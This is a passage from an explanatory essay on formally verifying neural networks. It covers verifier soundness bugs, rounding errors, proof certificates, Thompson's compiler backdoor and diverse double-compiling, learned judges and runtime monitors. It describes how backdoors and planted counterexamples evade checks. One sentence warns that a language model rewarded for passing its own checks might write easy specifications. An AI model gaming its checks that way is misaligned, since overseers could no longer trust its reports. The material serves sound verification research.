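Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this problem by planting the counterexamples themselves. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and right answers almost everywhere nearby, and kept the 206 planted inputs that strong search methods couldn't find. On one network with nine of these inputs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported all nine cases as safe in one of its two modes. Both tools relied on the same software library, which handled every pooling layer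 as if its window moved by exactly the window's width, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. An older version of a third verifier, Marabou, wrongly reported 29 of 30 cases as safe on three other networks, and its developers could only guess at the cause.

Rounding causes a different kind of failure. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 if evaluated from left to right and 1 if the subtraction is done first. A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at almost every step. The exact network is therefore another abstraction of the deployed one, and it needs its own transfer condition.

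Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built test networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer running them does arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the resulting change in behaviour in at least some of these networks. A verifier could avoid the problem if it were given the precision, rounding and order of every operation, but parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

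Even a formally verified program can fail in this way. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof. It certifies an image if the network's score for its preferred answer exceeds every other score by more than L·r, where r is the largest allowed change to the image and L limits how fast that margin can shrink as the image changes. For ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates Murray found were all for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. But when Murray altered the weights of a digit-recognition network to enlarge its rounding errors, its accuracy hardly changed and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images. At least 24 of them had a neighbour within r that the network classified differently.

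Murray's repair keeps L and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs, so the lead has to be large enough to cover both. A larger L wouldn't be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Formally verifying an entire network verifier is close to infeasible, so researchers use a method from older kinds of automated reasoning. The verifier writes a proof of its answer, and a much simpler program checks the proof. A bug in the verifier then can't get a false "safe" accepted, because a false claim has no valid proof. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the contest.

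A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so an unsafe output would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Suppose they include

2x + y ≤ 4, x + 2y ≤ 5 and x + y ≥ 4.

Adding the first two gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, while multiplying the last by 3 gives 3x + 3y ≥ 12. These can't both hold, so no unsafe output exists in this case. The proof consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 3. By *Farkas's lemma*, such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution.

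An optimisation program finds the multipliers, and the checker needs only multiplication and addition to check them. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities and multipliers. If the verifier exports the multipliers as exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes, rounding errors in the search don't matter.

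A complete proof splits the problem according to which units are active and gives multipliers for each case. The number of cases, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduced proof size by 37 to 82% by removing steps that the conclusion doesn't need. This cut checking time by 30 to 88% but lengthened verification by 7 to 20%.

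The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its core applies Farkas's lemma correctly, but they left a soundness proof for the whole checker to future work.

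On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ version. Marabou took only about 0.92 seconds to solve the problems and write the proofs. So checking a proof can take much longer than finding it, even though the checker is a simpler program.

Methods with statistical guarantees are further behind. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees don't yet produce proofs of this kind, and checking them would require formal libraries of probability theory.

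### One proof for the property and one for the abstraction

Many verifiers simplify the network first to save time, but a proof about the simplified network doesn't automatically apply to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a framework with two separate proofs. The first proves the property claim, that the simplified network never gives an unsafe output, and the second proves the transfer claim, that the simplified network overapproximates the original. Together they imply that the original network is safe.

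The simplification removes several neurons and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, three of five neurons have outputs of 0, 0 and between 0.09 and 0.11, with weights of 1, 1 and −5. Together they add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the network's output, so this interval replaces them. The checker receives both networks and repeats this calculation layer by layer. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the neurons.

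The example also shows how easily such a step can go wrong. In the paper's query for the verifier, the interval changes to −0.05 to 0.45, apparently because these are the bounds the paper gives for the whole output. For one input, the original network outputs 0.2, but this query allows only outputs of at least 0.6. A verifier could therefore prove something about the query that is false of the original network. Checking the second proof would catch this error, because a checker that recalculated the interval would reject the one in the query.

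Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested the framework. It also depends on having the original network's weights, so that a program can compare the two networks. A program can't take a physical warehouse as input, so it can't compare an abstraction with the warehouse in the same way.

### Proofs written by AI

If a small program checks a proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The best-known checker of this kind is Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's *kernel*, the part that has to be right, at about 5,000 lines of C++.

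In November 2026, an AI system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also understood it. The certificate would be just as good even if nobody knew how the system had found the proof.

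Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people care about. Anthropic published a Claude model's machine-checked proofs about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One result was a new attack on certain lattice problems. Lean could confirm the theorem, but a panel of cryptographers had to judge whether the attack broke the encryption standards in use. They concluded that it did not.

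Murray divided the work in a similar way. Generative AI helped develop the theory and its proof in Rocq, another proof checker, while Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. A separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates, so a bug in it could still produce a false one.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to narrow this gap in *TorchLean* by defining the network in Lean. They use the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it, and they treat outside verifiers only as untrusted sources of certificates. The proof does not cover the code for graphics processors, as they state explicitly. They also warn about ordinary mistakes in converting a network from one format to another. For example, if the conversion changes how an image's edges are padded, the certificate may be valid for a different network from the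 one in use.

### Thompson's compiler

A proof checker is a program, so its users also have to trust the compiler that turned its source code into machine code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained why reading the source code isn't enough to trust the program.

Thompson described a compiler with a hidden addition. It inserts a secret password when it compiles the login program, and it inserts the hidden addition again when it compiles a new version of the compiler. An attacker can then delete the addition from the compiler's source code, and the compiled compiler will keep inserting it into new versions. Someone could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't entirely write themselves.

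David A. Wheeler developed a reply in the 2000s, called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, which supposedly compiled itself from its published source code, and B is an unrelated compiler. The tester uses B to compile A's source code into a new compiler, which should behave like A but has different machine code because B generated it. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A has no hidden addition and always gives the same output for the same input, the result must be bit-for-bit identical to A's machine code.

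A match doesn't rule out that B contains the same sabotage. But it is easier to believe that two unrelated compilers don't share the same sabotage than that a given compiler has none, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test with a third compiler.

The test works because there is exactly one right output. Two world models trained separately on the same warehouse data will never match bit for bit, so small disagreements between them are expected. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because both may predict that the shortcut is safe if no forklift appears in the data for it.

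### When checking leaves less to trust

A check shortens the regress if what must be trusted afterwards is simpler or better tested than what had to be trusted before. Experience with compilers suggests that this can work. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in the middle stages of CompCert, which its proof covers. The bugs they did find in CompCert were outside the proof, including one caused by a description of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number.

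The methods in the earlier sections require trust in very different things. For a neural abstraction of known equations, it can be enough to trust a small proof checker, the computer it runs on, and the equations, whose limits engineers usually know.

When only measurements of the system are available, the regress in Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian's method stops at B, the assumed bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics. A proof checker could confirm every later step without making B any more certain.

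For conformal prediction, the checks end with the assumption that the cases are exchangeable. This is a claim about where the cases came from, so the evidence for it is a record of how people collected them and what has changed since. For sparse autoencoder features, the checks end with human judgement, for example about whether a passage is deceptive, and people can disagree about that even when they have all the facts.

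Sometimes, though, the check is itself a learned model. For example, a second language model grades the feature labels that the first one wrote, or an ensemble of networks flags transitions on which its members disagree. The checker is then about as hard to understand as what it checks, so the regress gets longer.

Such a judge can still be useful if its task is easier, as recognising spilled Skittles in an image is easier than predicting which movement will spill them. People also have to measure the judge's errors on cases with known answers, as Zhou and colleagues did for verifiers.

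Adding more judges of the same kind may help very little. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of false labels. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false labels get past both. But if both were trained on similar text, the second might miss 80% of the false labels that the first missed, so that 8% get past both.

### Recalibration, independent checks and direct tests

Delgrange proposes making verification a continuous comparison between the world model and the environment, with no final check. The agent tracks how errors in the model affect its own chance of meeting the specification. If the safety margin gets too small, the verifier can block a change of policy or direct the agent to collect data where the model is uncertain. The current error estimate would also limit how far ahead the agent plans.

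This would solve a problem with fixed guarantees, which go out of date when the policy changes. But an error estimate still depends on what the agent has seen. If a forklift crosses the shortcut on one trip in 200, an agent that recalibrates after 100 trips has a 61% chance of not having encountered one. Collecting data where the model is uncertain may also be dangerous, since the agent might have to drive in front of the forklift.

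Delgrange also suggests a way to deal with new situations. A language model would write a specification and a small program that serves as a world model, and a model checker would test the program against the specification. Passing the check could also serve as a reward for training the language model. But because the same language model writes both, passing shows only that they are consistent with each other, and rewarding it might teach the language model to write specifications that are easy to meet. The proposal also includes trying out the resulting policy and collecting new data, and only that step can show whether the program describes the environment. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

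Another approach is to combine checks that fail for different reasons. For the pan of wax on the hotplate, a thermostat that cuts the power at 72°C would need no encoder, world model or training data. It could break, but probably not because of a misleading camera image. The bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared shows that having different developers doesn't make two checks independent. Somebody has to examine what code, data and sensors they share.

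Testing the concrete system directly avoids the transfer claim, though it still assumes that the tests resemble later use. If N independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For a robot that is allowed to drop at most one parcel in a thousand, 3,000 trials without a drop are enough, and a learned abstraction may not be worth building.

Testing alone can't practically show that disasters are rare enough. Aviation rules set a target of less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each kind of failure. Showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. This is the main reason to want a proof, which requires a model of the system.

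### Can anyone verify a model of the physical world?

In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising Moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Brian Cantwell Smith used this incident in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that a proof can only show that a program matches its specification. If the people who wrote both didn't think of the Moon, the program can be proved correct and still report moonrise as an attack.

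*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) makes a similar case against proofs that an AI system won't cause physical harm. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of what it does in a human body, and measurements of that body detailed enough to set the model's starting state. Dickson doubted that AI would help enough with such models in time. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but this doesn't provide the missing measurements.

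One reply is that a model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and the other proponents of guaranteed safe AI want world models that represent their own uncertainty. Where nobody knows what will happen, the model can allow a range of outcomes. A warehouse model can leave out the forklifts' schedule if it assumes that a forklift could come out of any doorway at any moment, at up to its top speed.

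This works, but a model that allows more behaviour is easier to believe and lets us prove less. If forklifts can drive at 3 metres per second and the robot needs 2 seconds to stop, the robot has to stay more than 6 metres from every doorway it can't see through. In a crowded warehouse, that may leave it nowhere to go.

Engineers can also change the robot's environment to fit the model. A locked gate that keeps forklifts out of the robot's area makes their behaviour irrelevant, and inspecting a gate is much easier than predicting traffic. Factories have long put industrial robots behind fences for the same reason. The run-time monitors in the Safeguarded AI thesis can add some protection when an assumption fails.

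These replies seem convincing for machines in places that people can measure and fence off, but they are much weaker when the harm depends on how people react. A forklift has a top speed, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on how a chatbot's message might affect its reader. A model that allows every possible reaction can't be used to prove any message safe, and nobody yet knows how to justify a narrower model.
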